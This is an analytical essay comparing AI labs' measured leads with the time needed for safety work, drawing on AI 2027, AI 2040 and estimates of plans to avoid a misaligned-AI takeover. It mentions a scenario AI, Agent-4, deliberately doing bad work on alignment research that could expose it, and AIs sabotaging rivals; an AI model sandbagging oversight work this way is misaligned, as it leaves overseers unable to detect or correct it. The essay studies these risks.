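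DeepCent catches up in December, before Safer-2 is ready. OpenBrain pulls ahead again only because the President has effectively shut down the five next-best American companies and had them sell it most of their computing power. This raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's share. So even in the hopeful version of the story, a two-month lead doesn't cover three months of safety work, and a government has to provide the extra time. The writers also decided that the alignment work would succeed, so the ending shows that such a sequence is coherent, but it is no evidence that three months would be enough.

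Eli Lifland, who worked on both scenarios, has estimated how well several plans would turn out if the United States attempted them starting in early 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) lists Lifland's median estimates and the range of odds that five of the authors give for each plan happening.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI capable of a takeover | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Odds that it happens |
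|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China's AI program | About 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading lab spends part of its lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Plan C takes only about a month longer than plan D, yet Lifland rates its chances 15 points higher. A month is so short that most of the difference presumably comes from how a willing company uses its time. Plan A, with five more years, adds another 32 points. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise figures, which are judgements by people who already favor plan A. Still, they are some evidence against the idea that a lead shorter than a year is worthless.

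Lifland estimates that plan C would fail to prevent a takeover 60 percent of the time. Greenblatt and Larsen themselves write that a misaligned takeover is arguably the plan's most likely outcome. *AI 2040* calls it "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan", because a few months aren't enough for safety teams that are small, rushed and too optimistic about their own work. In his interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo called the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* a "terrifying path" that nobody should aim for.

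The plan's biggest problem is that the AIs doing the research may themselves be misaligned. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 deliberately does bad work on the small part of alignment research that could expose it. People therefore have to check the results, and Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to become the bottleneck. Once it does, *s* stops growing even if the AIs get smarter.

A company may be unwilling to wait even that long. *What's the short timeline plan?* discusses what one could advise a lab that expects to build AGI by 2027 and won't accept a delay of more than three months. The leads between American labs in 2024 and 2025 were about three months, so a lab with a lead of that size that paused for three months would have none left after the handover.

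### Counting from the first outsider

A leader can also gain time by getting its closest rivals to agree to slow down with it. Its lead is then the gap between it and the most advanced developer outside the agreement.

| Who slows down | First outsider | Time until the outsider catches up |
|---|---|---|
| One lab | Another American lab | 8 days to 4.3 months |
| All leading American labs | The best Chinese lab | About 3 to 10 months |
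| The United States and China | A hidden project with 1.5 percent of the chips | More than 10 years, by the AI Futures Project's estimate |

An agreement among American labs would be enough for a six-month margin on some measures, but not for a year. Export controls could lengthen the lead. In the extreme example of a follower that gets no new chips and can't train on the leader's outputs, the lead came to about two years. Better security would help too, but according to Rodriguez, the measures that might stop Chinese spies would slow the labs down in their race against each other, so the labs don't try very hard. Lifland estimates that sabotaging China's program would gain one or two years compared with a race, at the risk of war.

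Only the agreement with China reaches the margins that MIRI named in 2017. In *AI 2040*, both countries declare their chips, inspect each other's data centers and at first pause all new training. They then let capabilities rise together, pause again in 2035 when AI matches the top human experts, and resume progress toward superintelligence in 2040. Unlike MIRI, *AI 2040* holds that people can delay superintelligence until the world is ready but can't prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

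According to Astral Codex Ten, the reasoning behind the ten years is that the inspectors could find about 98.5 percent of existing chips, and a country that hid the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with them. The AI Futures Project gives such a project a less than 10 percent chance of staying hidden and progressing fast enough.

The decade depends heavily on slow progress in algorithms. Suppose a dangerous system needs all the AI compute a country has today, and a hidden project has 1.5 percent of it and gets no more. The project then needs 67 times as much compute as it has. If better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold every year, the project will have enough in log 67 / log 3 = 3.8 years. If they cut it only 1.5-fold a year, that takes 10.4 years. *AI 2040* includes measures to slow algorithmic research, and favors progress through bigger data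 centers because governments can switch those off.

But under *AI 2040*, nearly all AI research would also be public, so a hidden project could use every published improvement. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that free publication has driven most progress in AI, and that any serious slowdown would have to restrict it. The reply was that restrictions on speech would probably make risks and safety claims harder for the public to judge. Another commenter, who had worked on the scenario for months, would prefer to gain more than 25 years, or to restrict the supply of chips more tightly, which might gain 15 to 30 years.

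*Total research transparency would be nice* concedes that under the agreement the United States would give up much of its lead over China, and American companies would lose most of the value of their secrets. In effect, America would exchange a lead of months over China for a lead of years over everybody else. China has reason to sign because it is behind. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that being behind also gives China a reason to cheat, since the agreement would slow America down even if China's hidden project failed.

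An agreement with China would, if it held, give a careful project far more time than any measured lead. The authors estimate a 3 to 15 percent chance of reaching one, whether or not it then held.

### What six months are worth when AI does the research

All these comparisons treat a month as a fixed amount of progress. At the recent average of 14 ECI points a year, a six-month lead is worth 7 points, but if AI tripled the pace of progress, the same lead would be worth 21. *AI 2027* attributes about half of progress to algorithms and the other half to additional compute. If AI sped up only the algorithmic half, that half would have to go five times as fast for the overall pace to triple.

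A lead can grow in points without growing in time, because the follower may speed up too. The table starts from a lead of six months and 7 points.

| What happens | Lead in points | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody speeds up | 7 | 6 months |
| The leader triples its pace, and the follower does so six months later | 21 | 6 months |
| Both triple their pace at once | 7 | 2 months |
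| Only the leader triples its pace (after one year) | 35 | 30 months |

In the second case, the follower makes the same progress as the leader six months later, so it stays six months behind however large the gap in their scores. Both labs could speed up at once if the leader sells the AI that does the research, or if somebody steals it.

If AI speeds up research at both the leading lab and its rival, the lead shrinks more than the extra time needed for safety. Suppose a careful project has a six-month lead and needs six extra months for safety work. Half of that work is research that AI can speed up, and half takes calendar time, such as observing a model over long use or waiting for people to understand a result. Without a speed-up, the lead just about covers the work. If both labs move three times as fast, the research takes one month and the rest still takes three, so the project needs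 four months, but its rival catches up in two.

In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up the leader's research more than its rival's. In August 2027, it makes algorithmic research 25 times as fast at OpenBrain, the leader, and 10 times as fast at DeepCent. If only half of progress speeds up, OpenBrain's overall pace is 13 times normal, and its two-month lead is worth 26 months of ordinary progress. This assumes that OpenBrain keeps its best systems to itself, whereas real leaders have mostly sold theirs within months.

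So far, leaders and rivals seem to have sped up together. The frontier's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024. American rivals had taken almost a year to match GPT-4, but took only three or four months to match the levels that leaders set over the following year. More companies were competing by then, so faster progress can't fully explain the shorter gaps. Still, leads measured in months shrank as progress sped up, which should worry anyone who expects automated research to give a careful leader more time.

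### Sudden jumps and stronger systems

Steady rates may be a bad guide to the period that matters, because if a lab discovers a much better method, its old position in the race is a poor predictor of its new one. Leaders have made two such jumps since 2022, with GPT-4 and with the first reasoning model, and neither put the leader a full year ahead of the closest rival. Followers can jump too, as Meta did when a single release took it from almost 19 months behind to two. A leader that planned to use a six-month lead might therefore lose most of it in a day.

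The most dangerous jump for an agreement like *AI 2040* would be an algorithm that needs so little compute that inspectors can't find the project using it. A participant in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* thinks this is unlikely, because big leaps that work on far less compute than the frontier uses have been rare. A commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large scale. Both points make it less likely that an unknown group will suddenly overtake everyone, but they are less reassuring about another leading lab, which already has the chips.

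A jump could also make a short lead enough. MIRI's 2017 strategy required a project to stay ahead only until its AGI had carried out the task that would end the danger. Officials in *AI 2027* wonder whether a six-month advantage in cyberwarfare could leave an opponent blind and defenseless. Greenblatt and Larsen list sabotage as one way a leader's AIs might hold competitors back after the handover. However, the leader has to trust its AI before giving it such a task, so the safety work still has to come first.

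MIRI could fairly object to comparing its margins with today's gaps, because its margins are for systems far more capable than any that labs have released. Fixing a chatbot in a few weeks doesn't show how long it would take to fix one of those systems. The optimists' best evidence comes from today's models, so it has the same limitation. MIRI's objection protects its claim from contrary evidence, but it also means MIRI can't cite today's models to support a margin of one or two years.

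The measured leads will be more relevant to the question once AI does most of the research at a leading lab. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that this will happen within about two years. Outsiders may not notice at first. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that it would be unacceptable for the public to learn of fully automated research six months late, but he mentioned no law that would prevent it. During those six months, anyone comparing public releases would still be measuring the old lead.
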